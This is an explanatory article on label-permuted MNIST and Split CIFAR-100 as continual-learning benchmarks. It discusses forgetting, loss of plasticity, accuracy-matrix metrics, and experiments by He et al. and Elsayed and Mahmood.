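# Label-permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100: what two continual learning benchmarks measure about retention and plasticity

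## Retention, plasticity and how a sequence of tasks measures them

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks so that it can handle all of them. A task is a stretch of training during which the data and the correct answers follow one fixed rule. For most models, developers instead collect the whole data set first, draw examples from it in random order, often many times over, and finish training before anyone uses the model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical setting as one where a model learns its material piece by piece and should behave as if it had seen everything at once. An easy way to achieve this is to keep every old example and train on all the data again whenever something new arrives. But that takes a lot of storage and computation, and privacy may rule it out, so most research looks for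 methods that come close to the same result while training on little more than the new data.

Such a model needs both retention and plasticity. Retention, which many papers call stability, is how well the network still performs on earlier tasks, or still holds what it learned on them. Plasticity is how well it can still learn from new data. Researchers study both with Label-permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, two tests that need little compute and each turn a familiar image collection into a sequence of tasks.

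### The networks and the images

The classifiers in these tests are neural networks, which are stacks of layers whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The layers before the last one turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, that is more useful for telling classes apart. The last layer, called the output head, converts the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A network may use one head for all tasks or a separate head for each. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses a shared head for its MNIST tasks and a separate head for each CIFAR-100 task.

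MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes, 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) divides them into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) chose MNIST for *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* because small networks do well on it, which made it practical to run sequences of hundreds of tasks under many different conditions.

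CIFAR-100 is harder than MNIST. It contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, including beavers, tulips, bicycles and skyscrapers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 500 training images and 100 test images for each class. CIFAR-100 therefore has roughly a twelfth as many training images per class as MNIST, which has about 6,000 per digit.

In label-permuted MNIST, each new task keeps the digit images and reassigns the ten labels among the ten digits. Split CIFAR-100 divides the 100 classes into tasks, often ten tasks of ten classes or twenty tasks of five, and the model trains on one task at a time.

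"Permuted MNIST" on its own usually refers to a benchmark in which each task rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way and leaves the labels unchanged. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the name in this sense, as do Dohare and colleagues. Label-permuted MNIST is a different test, so scores on the two are not interchangeable.

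### Two ways to fail

For each training example, the network assigns a score to every possible label. The training procedure compares these scores with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient, a list with one number per weight, gives this direction. Training on a second task changes the same weights that solved the first, and without more examples from the first task, training does not correct any errors this causes on that task.

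*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) shows that whether a training step on one example helps or harms another depends on the dot product of their error gradients. The step also improves the other example if the dot product is positive, and partly undoes what was learned from it if the dot product is negative. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes how conflicting gradients overwrite the representations of old tasks. It also describes a drift in the output layer, where updates for new classes move the boundaries between existing classes towards the new ones. An old image can then be misclassified even if its features have barely changed.

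Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on later tasks. Loss of plasticity is a decline, over many tasks, in the ability to learn new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) distinguish poor performance on old examples, which indicates forgetting, from poor learning of new ones, which indicates loss of plasticity.

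A network can forget old tasks without losing its ability to learn new ones, or lose that ability without forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network, with no protection against forgetting, on 20 pixel-permuted MNIST tasks of 1,000 examples each. It reached 78% accuracy on the first task and 82% on the nineteenth, so its ability to learn had not suffered. By then, its accuracy on the first task had fallen to 45%, and its accuracy on the second had fallen from 79% to 29%.

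The opposite case comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Dohare and colleagues built 2,000 tasks from it, and each task required a network to tell two classes apart. They tested each task only right after training on it, so forgetting old tasks could not have directly lowered the scores. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

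Output heads complicate this kind of measurement. According to Dohare and colleagues, an earlier study by Chaudhry and colleagues seemed to show loss of plasticity in a network that gained new outputs with every task, but most of the effect came from interference by the old outputs and went away once the old heads were removed. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that abrupt switches between tasks may also exaggerate the loss of plasticity. Both benchmarks usually switch tasks abruptly.

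The two abilities also conflict. Freezing a network's weights after the first task fully preserves its performance on that task but prevents it from learning any others, while letting the weights adapt freely to each new task tends to overwrite the earlier ones. Most methods are designed to balance the two.

A network can become worse at an old task while keeping much of the knowledge it used to solve it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points to earlier findings that brief training on a few old examples can undo some forgetting, which suggests that the network still had the knowledge but could not use it. One way to check is a linear probe, in which the researcher freezes the features, trains a new output layer on the old task and measures its accuracy. Ordinary test accuracy cannot show whether the knowledge remains, because it also depends on the network's current output layer.

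### The accuracy matrix

Most papers before 2017 reported only the average accuracy across all tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also wanted to measure transfer and forgetting, so they proposed testing the network on all T tasks each time it finishes one, including tasks it has not yet trained on. The results form a T × T matrix R, in which R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i.

The top corner of their matrix for the plain network on pixel-permuted MNIST shows how to read one. The figures are percentages, and the first row gives accuracy before any training.

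| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| After task 1 | 78.4 | 12.6 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| After task 2 | 73.7 | 79.4 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| After task 3 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 77.8 | 11.8 |
| After task 4 | 52.5 | 63.6 | 75.9 | 77.9 |

Each column shows the accuracy on one task as training proceeds. The diagonal, from 78.4% to 77.9%, gives the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it. Entries below the diagonal are for tasks learned earlier, and in this table they fall as training continues. Entries above it are for tasks not yet learned, and they are near 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits.

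Four averages summarise the matrix. In the formulas, b(j) is the untrained network's accuracy on task j.

- Average accuracy = (1/T) × the sum of R(T,j) over all T tasks. This is the mean of the last row.
- Learning accuracy = (1/T) × the sum of R(j,j) over all T tasks. This is the mean of the diagonal.
- Backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) × the sum of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over tasks 1 to T−1. This is the mean change on old tasks between learning them and the end of training, and a negative value means forgetting.
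- Forward transfer = (1/(T−1)) × the sum of R(j−1,j) − b(j) over tasks 2 to T. This is the head start on a task that the network has not yet trained on.

If the sequence above had stopped at four tasks, average accuracy would be 67.5, learning accuracy 78.4, backward transfer −14.5 and forward transfer about 1.1.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined all of these in 2017 except learning accuracy, which comes from Riemer and colleagues. Recent papers still use them. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the 2017 measures and the mean of the diagonal, and *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) uses learning accuracy to measure plasticity. A common alternative to backward transfer is forgetting, which compares the final accuracy on each old task with the best accuracy the network reached on it. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) notes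 that forgetting measured this way is never smaller than the negative of backward transfer.

Learning accuracy is an imperfect measure of plasticity because tasks differ in difficulty. A low figure might come from a network that has stopped learning well or from a hard set of classes. Wang and colleagues list a measure that accounts for this by comparing the network's accuracy on its newest task with that of a fresh network after joint training, meaning training on the data of all tasks so far at once.

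Papers define forward transfer less consistently than the other three measures, so a reader has to check the formula in each one. *FreeMOCA* (2026) averages every entry above the diagonal and subtracts no baseline. For the same network on the four tasks above, its formula would give about 11, while the 2017 formula gives about 1. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* uses a linear probe on frozen features and subtracts the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network's features, which is 18.5% on its Split CIFAR-100.

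Wang and colleagues credit forward transfer to the 2017 paper but measure something different. They take the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it and subtract the accuracy of a fresh network trained on that task alone. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues had already used a metric of this type in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020). On a sequence of ten-class CIFAR-10 followed by five groups of CIFAR-100 classes, their method gained 6.1 points over separate training. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that holds important weights near their old values, gained 0.17 points.

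The 2017 version measures how well a network does on a task before any training on it, and for most benchmarks the result is bound to be close to chance. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made this point about tasks that are identified to the network only by a number. The later version compares how well the network learns the task with how well a new network learns it, which is much closer to measuring plasticity.

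### One score, two profiles

Average accuracy is the figure that most papers lead with, and it follows exactly from learning accuracy and backward transfer. Start with the final accuracy on any one task and split it into what the network first achieved and what changed afterwards:

R(T,j) = R(j,j) + [R(T,j) − R(j,j)]

Now add this up over all T tasks. The left side comes to T times average accuracy, and the first terms on the right come to T times learning accuracy. The brackets come to (T−1) times backward transfer, because the bracket for the last task is R(T,T) − R(T,T), which is zero, and the other T−1 brackets are exactly the ones that backward transfer averages. Dividing by T gives

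average accuracy = learning accuracy + ((T−1)/T) × backward transfer

Over a sequence of ten tasks, a learner with learning accuracy 90 and backward transfer −20 has a final average accuracy of 90 − 0.9 × 20 = 72. A learner with learning accuracy 72 that forgets nothing also ends at 72. The final average alone therefore doesn't show whether a learner learned each task well and then lost a good part of it, or learned each task less well and kept it all.

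This happens in practice. Riemer and colleagues compared several learners on 20 tasks of pixel-permuted MNIST, and three of them finished within half a point of each other:

| Learner | Learning accuracy | Change by the end | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate small network for each task | 55.80 | none | 55.80 |
| One plain network | 69.18 | −13.76 | 55.42 |
| Gradient episodic memory, 200 stored examples | 79.84 | −24.42 | 55.42 |

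The separate networks cannot forget, since no later task touches their weights, but each is small and learns from only 1,000 examples. Their average also varied a good deal between runs, by about 4.8 points. Gradient episodic memory, the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, stores a few old examples and alters any update that would raise the error on them. With so few in store it learned new tasks best of the three and forgot most. (The columns add up without the factor 19/20 because Riemer and colleagues average the change over all 20 tasks, the last one included.)

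Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) recommend preferring the model with larger backward and forward transfer when two models have similar average accuracy. But the identity implies that if average accuracy is equal, the model with larger backward transfer has lower learning accuracy. On their criterion, the separate small networks would beat the other two learners in the table, although they were the worst at learning new tasks. That may be the right choice where old tasks matter most.

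*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) objects that average accuracy favours retention, since T−1 of its T tasks are old. This is true of the most recent task alone. With 20 tasks, ten extra points on the last one raise the average by half a point. Learning accuracy over the whole sequence, however, counts in full. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) objects more simply that the score mixes learning, retention and interference, and measures plasticity by accuracy during training instead.

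Even the mean of the diagonal can miss loss of plasticity, because it doesn't show the trend across tasks. A learner whose accuracy on each new task falls steadily from 95 to 85 has the same learning accuracy, 90, as one that scores 90 every time. Detecting the decline requires comparing the diagonal entries in order, over enough tasks. In the ImageNet experiments of Dohare and colleagues, some training settings produced accuracy that rose over the early tasks and fell only later, so a short sequence can end while the network still seems to be improving.

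## The first label-permuted MNIST experiment: tasks that contradict one another

Label-permuted MNIST seems to have entered continual learning in June 2019, in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*, by He, Sygnowski and colleagues at DeepMind. The paper studies networks that are not told which task they are in or when the task changes. He, Sygnowski and colleagues argued that existing methods for this setting assume that a single set of weights could fit everything the network has seen so far. They used label-permuted MNIST to show that this assumption can fail, because no single set of weights fits all of its tasks.

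### Shuffling labels instead of pixels

For each task, a random permutation of the ten labels decides which label each digit gets. There are 10! = 3,628,800 such permutations. All images of a digit share the same new label, whereas in random-label MNIST each image gets its own. Two tasks might treat the first five digits like this (the numbers are invented):

| The image shows | Correct label in task A | Correct label in task B |
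|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |

The correct label for the same picture of a 0 is 3 in task A and 7 in task B. The digit 2 happens to have the same label in both tasks.

Xu He and colleagues shuffled labels instead of pixels so that a network could not identify the task from the images. In pixel-permuted MNIST it can, because each task scrambles its images in its own way. A large enough network can therefore learn a different rule for each way of scrambling, and the rules need not conflict. In *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates*, Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2020) developed a method that stores no old data, and one version still had about 94% accuracy after ten pixel-permuted tasks.

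Giving old inputs new answers is a much older idea than the benchmark. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a neural network a similar exercise in 1989, it forgot the first list catastrophically. Label-permuted MNIST removes a cue that their network had. According to *APECS*, a paper on a model of associative memory, the network's input included the list as well as the syllable, so "dax, list 1" and "dax, list 2" were different inputs and the network could in principle have kept both answers.

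Shuffled labels also appeared in research on meta-learning, which trains a system on many small tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) trained networks on short episodes of handwritten characters from Omniglot, which has over 1,600 character classes with a few examples of each. They shuffled the labels between episodes so that the networks could not slowly learn in their weights which character goes with which label. With five classes per episode, a feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier examples in the episode, scored 19.5% on the tenth example of a class, about what guessing gives. A network with an external memory, which could look up labels from earlier in the same episode, scored 98.1%.

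One of the MNIST test streams in *Towards Neural Network Patching* (2018) resembles label-permuted MNIST. It first uses the labels 0 to 4 for images of those digits, then reuses them for images of 5 to 9. Each label changes meaning, but no image has two correct labels, so one network could learn both halves of the stream.

### The best possible score without a cue

After training, a network with one output head gives one answer per image. He et al. treat the task as a hidden variable. The correct label y = f(x, c) depends on both the image x and the task c, but the network receives only x. If its answer for x is right in one task, it is wrong in every task that gives x a different label. A larger network doesn't help, and neither does storing old examples, because their labels would contradict the new ones.

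van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, sort continual learning problems by the function that the network has to learn, and their scheme makes it easy to see where this test belongs. In task-incremental learning the network always knows the task, so the function takes the image and the task and returns a label. Permuted labels cause no trouble there. In domain-incremental learning the function takes only the image, and with permuted labels there is no such function. Class-incremental learning requires the network to work out from the image which task it belongs to, which is also impossible, since all the tasks share the same images.

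A network's best possible accuracy can be calculated. Suppose it recognises every digit perfectly and has learned all the permutations, but has no information about which task an image comes from. Its best policy is to give each digit the label that is correct in the most tasks.

With two random permutations, the two labels of any given digit agree with probability 1/10. If they agree, the network can be right in both tasks, and if they differ, it can be right in only one. Its expected average accuracy is therefore

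0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%

With five tasks, each digit has five labels, and there are 10⁵ = 100,000 equally likely ways to assign them to that digit. The score depends on how many of the five labels are the same.

| Labels of one digit across five tasks | Ways | Tasks the best answer gets right |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 | 1 |
| One pair, or two pairs | 50,400 + 10,800 = 61,200 | 2 |
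| Three alike | 7,200 + 900 = 8,100 | 3 |
| Four alike | 450 | 4 |
| All alike | 10 | 5 |

For a single pair, for example, there are 10 ways to choose the two tasks that agree and 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to choose the labels, which makes 50,400. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 178,790, so the best answer is right in 1.79 tasks out of five on average, a ceiling of about 36%. The same counting gives 43% for three tasks and 38% for four, and the ceiling falls towards 10% as the number of tasks grows. These figures are averages over random permutations, so the ceiling for a particular set of tasks can differ. With two tasks, it is 50% if no digit keeps its label and 60% if two digits do.

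### What complete forgetting looks like

A random permutation leaves one class's label unchanged on average, however many classes there are, because each of n classes has a 1/n chance of keeping its label and n × 1/n = 1. One class is a tenth of the total for ten digits and a hundredth for 100 classes. With ten labels, about 37% of permutations leave no label in place, and another 37% leave exactly one.

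So a network that has learned the newest task perfectly will get about 10% on each earlier one, because it gives the old label only for digits whose label is the same in both tasks. Guessing would also score about 10%. Chance accuracy on an old task is therefore the expected result of learning the new task correctly, and it doesn't indicate damage to anything else in the network.

There is little room between the average accuracy of a network that forgets every earlier labelling and the ceiling for networks without a cue. A network that learns each of five tasks perfectly and always answers according to the newest one has learning accuracy 100 and backward transfer −90. The identity that links these measures to average accuracy gives 100 − 0.8 × 90 = 28, against a ceiling of 36. With two tasks it gives 100 − 0.5 × 90 = 55, which equals the ceiling, so a network that has completely given up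 the first labelling scores as well as any network without a cue can.

A network could raise its average accuracy on five tasks from 28% to 36% only by losing accuracy on the newest one. It would have to give each image its most common label across the five tasks, and even if it settled every tie in favour of the newest task, it would score only about 64% on that task. Few people would want that trade, so a method that raises average accuracy on label-permuted MNIST without a task cue is not obviously better at continual learning.

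### The next task is the old output layer in a new order

The contradiction concerns only the labels. A 0 still looks like a 0, and a network that can tell the ten digits apart for one task already has all the features it needs for the next. The output layer computes its ten scores as

z = Wh + b

Here h is the list of features, W is a table of weights with one row per label, and b holds one extra number per label. Row 3 of W and the entry of b for label 3 produce the score for label 3. In the example above, the network learned in task A to give images of 0 their highest score in row 3. In task B that score should be for label 7, so row 3 needs to move to position 7. Moving row 8 to position 0 does the same for images of 1. Row 5 stays where it is.

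Doing this for all ten rows gives a new table W′ = PW, where P is the matrix that reorders the rows, and a new b′ = Pb. The new scores are z′ = Pz, so each image has the same ten scores under different labels. If the network got 97% on task A, it now gets 97% on task B with its features unchanged.

He and colleagues used a network with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 300 units and ten outputs. The number of weights in each layer, including the extra number per unit, is

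- first hidden layer: 784 × 300 + 300 = 235,500
- second hidden layer: 300 × 300 + 300 = 90,300
- output layer: 300 × 10 + 10 = 3,010

The output layer has 3,010 of the network's 328,810 parameters, or 0.9%. Swapping its rows is always enough to adapt the network perfectly to the next task. Ordinary training instead adjusts all the layers, and the network must unlearn a strong preference for the old labels before the rows can be swapped.

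Label permutations test plasticity as well as retention. They never require new features, so a sequence of them tests whether a network can keep reassigning the features it has. Recent work, including *NeuMoSync* (2026), uses such sequences for this purpose.

### Five tasks and a batch of examples as a cue

He et al. presented five label-permuted tasks in a row. Each task lasted 1,000 iterations of 128 images, or slightly more than two passes through the training set. They compared two ordinary learners with three that first try to infer the task.

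The ordinary learners were Adam, a standard training algorithm with no protection against forgetting, and Bayesian gradient descent. The paper that introduced Bayesian gradient descent, *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (2018), tested it on pixel-permuted MNIST, among other benchmarks. It stores a mean μ and an uncertainty σ for every weight, and updates the mean by

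μ ← μ − η σ² × (expected gradient)

where η is a learning rate. Weights with a small σ, which matter most for what the network has learned so far, therefore change slowly. That is a sensible way to retain old answers if they are still right. Under permuted labels the old answers are wrong in the new task, so protecting them can only get in the way.

The other three learners split the job into two parts, which He and colleagues call "What" and "How". The What part infers the current task from recent labelled examples, and the How part uses the result to produce a network suited to that task. At each training step, the learner starts from its shared weights and adapts to the previous batch of 128 images and their labels. It then predicts the labels of the current batch and uses the error to update the shared weights with Bayesian gradient descent, which now protects what the tasks have in common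 instead of one task's answers.

The three learners differ in what they adapt:

- MetaBGD changes all the weights, starting from values that it has trained to be a good starting point.
- MetaCoG leaves the weights alone and adjusts a mask, which multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1.
- MetaELLA builds the network as a weighted sum of ten shared components and changes only the ten coefficients.

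After the fifth task, He and colleagues tested every learner on the test images of all five tasks. Before each test, they gave the learner a batch of labelled training images from that task. The task-inferring learners took five gradient steps on this batch, and Adam and Bayesian gradient descent did the same to keep the comparison fair.

All five learners did well on the last task. On the four earlier tasks, Adam and Bayesian gradient descent stayed at chance even after the five steps, while the other three recalled each task. He and colleagues then repeated the sequence with ten iterations per task. The task-inferring learners were almost perfect one iteration after each switch, while Adam and Bayesian gradient descent had to relearn every task. The accuracy of the task-inferring learners dropped sharply at each switch because their cue still came from the previous task. They gave the answers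 that were correct for that task, as one would expect if the tasks differ only in their labels.

The comparison isn't entirely even. He and colleagues tuned the size of the adaptation steps for the three task-inferring learners but ran Adam with its default settings, so Adam may have failed partly because five small steps can't move the weights far enough. They did tune Bayesian gradient descent, though, and it also failed. A fairer comparison would probably narrow the gap without closing it, since the task-inferring learners were trained throughout to adapt quickly in this way.

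### A cue that contains the answer

When tasks share the same images, labelled examples are a natural cue for identifying the task. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports a related result for CIFAR-10 divided into several tasks. Summary statistics of the pixels were nearly identical across tasks, with a cosine similarity above 0.997 (1 means exactly the same direction). Gradients computed with the correct labels had a similarity of −0.19, so they distinguished the tasks. Using the network's own predictions instead of the correct labels raised the similarity above 0.95 and made the gradients useless for telling tasks apart.

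But in label-permuted MNIST the labelled batch can reveal the whole permutation as well as identify the task. Nine labelled images of different digits are enough to determine a permutation of ten labels, and a random batch of 128 almost certainly contains all ten digits. A system that recognises digits but remembers nothing about any earlier labelling could read the permutation off the batch and score perfectly. Accuracy after the cue therefore measures how fast the network gets back to the right labelling once it has seen some examples, and high accuracy doesn't establish that the network had retained the old labelling. He and colleagues say they want to shift attention from "less forgetting to faster remembering". The test couldn't have measured retention without a cue, because the tasks contradict one another.

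MetaELLA's result is some evidence that the network stored the earlier labellings. MetaELLA can adjust only ten coefficients, and it is hard to see how that could produce any of 3.6 million permutations unless the shared components already contained the ones it needed. MetaBGD can change every weight, so fast relearning is a good enough explanation of its result.

Psychologists since Ebbinghaus have measured memory by the speed of relearning, and French credits Hetherington and Seidenberg with bringing this approach to neural networks. It can give very different results from measuring ordinary retention. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) trained small networks alternately on two MNIST tasks of two digits each and compared four training algorithms. RMSProp, a relative of Adam, retained the first task far better than the others,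 but plain gradient descent relearned it fastest. On Fashion MNIST, which uses pictures of clothes instead of digits, accuracy on the first task fell below 0.1% with all four algorithms, and plain gradient descent still relearned fastest. Ashley and colleagues recommend that studies of forgetting between tasks report both measures.

Fast relearning counts as memory, though, only if it is faster than learning something similar for the first time. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made this comparison with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model learned invented facts, then trained on about 3,000 others without reviewing the first ones until it had partly forgotten them. It relearned the old facts with about 18% fewer updates than it needed for facts it had never seen. It learned facts for which it had earlier learned a competing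 answer no faster than facts whose names and possible answers it had only seen before. The advantage therefore came from having learned the particular association, not from familiarity with the question.

He and colleagues tested recall only on the five permutations that the learners had trained on. Testing a sixth, unfamiliar permutation with the same batch of examples and the same five gradient steps would have shown how much of the recovery came from memory and how much from an ability to learn any relabelling quickly.

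## Label permutation in a long stream: telling forgetting from loss of plasticity

He and colleagues tested whether a network could return to one of five labellings it had already learned. Shuffled labels also allow a test in which the network trains on hundreds of labellings in a row, without returning to any, and the experimenter checks whether it learns the later ones better or worse than the early ones. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, ran such a test to find out whether forgetting or loss of plasticity was holding a learner back.

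### One million examples, one at a time

At each step of the stream, the network receives one image, predicts its label, sees the correct label and makes one update. It then discards the example, so it cannot replay old data, and it is not told when the task changes. A run lasts one million steps. Elsayed and Mahmood had in mind robots and other devices that learn while they work and may lack the memory to store their data.

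The score is online accuracy, the share of predictions that were correct when the network made them:

online accuracy = correct predictions / steps

Online accuracy depends on how quickly a network learns as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose a task lasts 2,500 steps. A network that gets 10% right for the first 500 steps and 90% after that has an online accuracy of 74%. If it stays at 10% for 1,500 steps before reaching 90%, its online accuracy is 42%, although its accuracy on a test at the end of the task would be the same. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) uses average accuracy during each task as a measure of plasticity for the same reason.

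Contradictory labels limit average accuracy but hardly affect online accuracy, because the network only has to predict the current task's labels and sees the correct label after every guess. With perfect features and instant learning, it would make at most one mistake per class after each shuffle. Over 2,500 steps, those mistakes would lower online accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points with ten classes, 1.9 with 47 and 4 with 100.

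### Shuffled pixels and shuffled labels

Elsayed and Mahmood built two kinds of stream. The first changes the pixel permutation of MNIST every 5,000 steps, for 200 tasks. The second changes the label permutation every 2,500 steps, for 400 tasks.

After a pixel shuffle, a unit that used to detect a stroke in one part of the image adds up pixels scattered across the whole image. The old features are useless, and the network should overwrite them as fast as it can. Forgetting them does no harm, so if accuracy falls from task to task, the network must be getting worse at learning. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026), which trains on 200 such tasks and scores online accuracy over the last 20, notes that a network gets no credit on this kind of stream for keeping what it has learned.

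The old network is still partly reusable after a pixel shuffle. The MNIST network has two hidden layers, of 300 and 150 units, and it could solve the next task as well as the last one if the columns of its first weight matrix were reordered to follow the pixels, with the later layers unchanged. But that reordering affects 784 × 300 = 235,200 weights, or 83% of the network, and the network has 5,000 examples to learn it from. After a label shuffle with ten classes, reordering the rows of the output layer affects 1,510 parameters, about 0.5% of the network.

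A falling curve could also mean that later tasks are harder. To check this, Elsayed and Mahmood ran a longer pixel stream, with 60,000 examples per task, and compared ordinary Adam with a version that restarted from a fresh network at each task. The restarted version performed about equally well on every task, so the tasks were about equally hard. Ordinary Adam got steadily worse and ended up below the restarted version, so its earlier training had become a handicap. Dohare and colleagues saw the same kind of decline whether the pixel order changed every 10,000, 100,000 or one million examples, and even their largest networks lost some plasticity.

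The features stay useful when the labels are shuffled, and the network gets more images to improve them with. A learner that keeps its features should therefore do better on each new labelling than on the last. If it doesn't, Elsayed and Mahmood infer that it is losing its features at each shuffle and relearning them. But loss of plasticity could also stop accuracy from rising or make it fall, so they needed a second measurement to distinguish it from forgetting.

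### Measuring both from the stream

The first measure, sample plasticity, is the share of the loss on an example that one update removes. If L is the loss before the update and L′ the loss on the same example just after it, then

p = max(1 − L′ / max(L, ε), 0)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 10%, and one update raises this to 20%. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61 and p = 1 − 1.61/2.30 = 0.30. If the update makes the prediction worse, p is 0, and if it removes the whole loss, p is 1. Averaging p over a window of examples gives the plasticity of that window, and the fall from one window to the next is the loss of plasticity. A network that averages 0.30 in the first window and 0.22 in the last has lost 0.08.

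An advantage of this measure is that it does not depend on whether old features are useful. However, it covers only the example the network has just trained on, so a larger step size will usually raise it, whether or not the network learns anything that helps with other images.

The second measure is windowed forgetting, the accuracy in one window minus the accuracy in the next:

F(k+1) = A(k) − A(k+1)

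Here A(k) is online accuracy in window k. Elsayed and Mahmood report the sum over all windows, which cancels to A(1) − A(T). A negative result means the learner improved, and they read a positive one as forgetting. The measure assumes that features from one task stay relevant to later tasks and that all tasks are equally hard. Label shuffling satisfies both assumptions almost by construction, since the images never change and no labelling is harder than another. Split CIFAR-100 would violate the assumption of equal difficulty.

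Three invented learners show how the measure behaves. The figures are percentages.

| Learner | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Overall forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps and improves its features | 40 | 50 | 60 | −20 |
| Starts from a fresh network at every task | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Learns each task less well than the last | 40 | 35 | 30 | +10 |

The learner in the middle row forgets everything at every shuffle and scores zero. A score is positive only if the learner does worse in the last window than in the first, and complete forgetting with intact plasticity doesn't cause that. A positive score is therefore at least as much a sign of lost plasticity as of forgetting. Comparing learners is more informative than looking at the sign. If one learner improves by 20 points on a stream and another improves by 2, the second has failed to build on something it could have used.

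The choice of windows also affects the forgetting score. Each window is twice as long as a task, so on the label streams the score compares the last 5,000 examples with the first 5,000, and the network has barely begun to learn during the first 5,000. A learner that starts slowly has more room to improve, so it can look better at retaining features than one that starts fast. Elsayed and Mahmood leave out the first half million steps when they measure plasticity.

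### Which learners improved

Their own method, utility-based perturbed gradient descent (UPGD), gives every weight a utility, an estimate of how much the loss would rise if that weight were zero. The update is

w ← w − α (gradient + noise) × (1 − u)

where α is the step size and u is the utility rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Useful weights change little, which should limit forgetting, while less useful ones change more and receive more random noise, which should keep them adaptable. The protection is mild. With the rescaling that they use, the most useful weight in the network has u = 0.73 and a weight of zero utility has u = 0.5, so the first still moves a little over half as far as the second for the same gradient.

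They compared UPGD with three groups of methods. Some, such as a streaming version of elastic weight consolidation, are designed only to reduce forgetting and pull important weights towards a running average of their past values. Others are designed to maintain plasticity, such as shrink and perturb, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and adds noise. The rest are ordinary training algorithms, including AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay (a steady pull of every weight towards zero).

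On shuffled pixels, the methods that address only forgetting kept losing accuracy, while UPGD and shrink-and-perturb maintained theirs. Sample plasticity and accuracy correlated strongly across methods. Accuracy is therefore a fair measure of plasticity on this stream, where forgetting doesn't affect it, but this result doesn't show that the same is true on the label streams.

The three label streams differ in much more than the number of classes:

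| | CIFAR-10 | EMNIST | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Colour photographs | Handwritten digits and letters | Colour photographs |
| Classes | 10 | 47 | 100 |
| Part of the network that learns | All of a small convolutional network | All of a network with two hidden layers | Two layers on top of a frozen, pretrained network |
| Examples per class in each task | 250 | about 53 | 25 |
| Share of classes that keep their label at a shuffle | 10% | about 2% | 1% |

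On CIFAR-10, every learner improved over the stream, and most showed no loss of plasticity. AdamW and other learners without a mechanism against forgetting levelled off at slightly above 40% accuracy, while the methods that protect important weights kept improving. This is the clearest evidence of forgetting, because the learners that levelled off could apparently still learn.

Most learners did lose plasticity on EMNIST. UPGD and most of the methods that protect weights kept improving, but streaming versions of synaptic intelligence and of RWalk, a method meant to address both forgetting and loss of plasticity, did not. The remaining methods mostly got worse. *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, included a control on EMNIST, a variant of UPGD that directs its noise at the less useful weights but lets the gradient change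 all weights freely. The variant's accuracy slowly declined, while full UPGD did significantly better, so protecting useful weights from the gradient made a difference.

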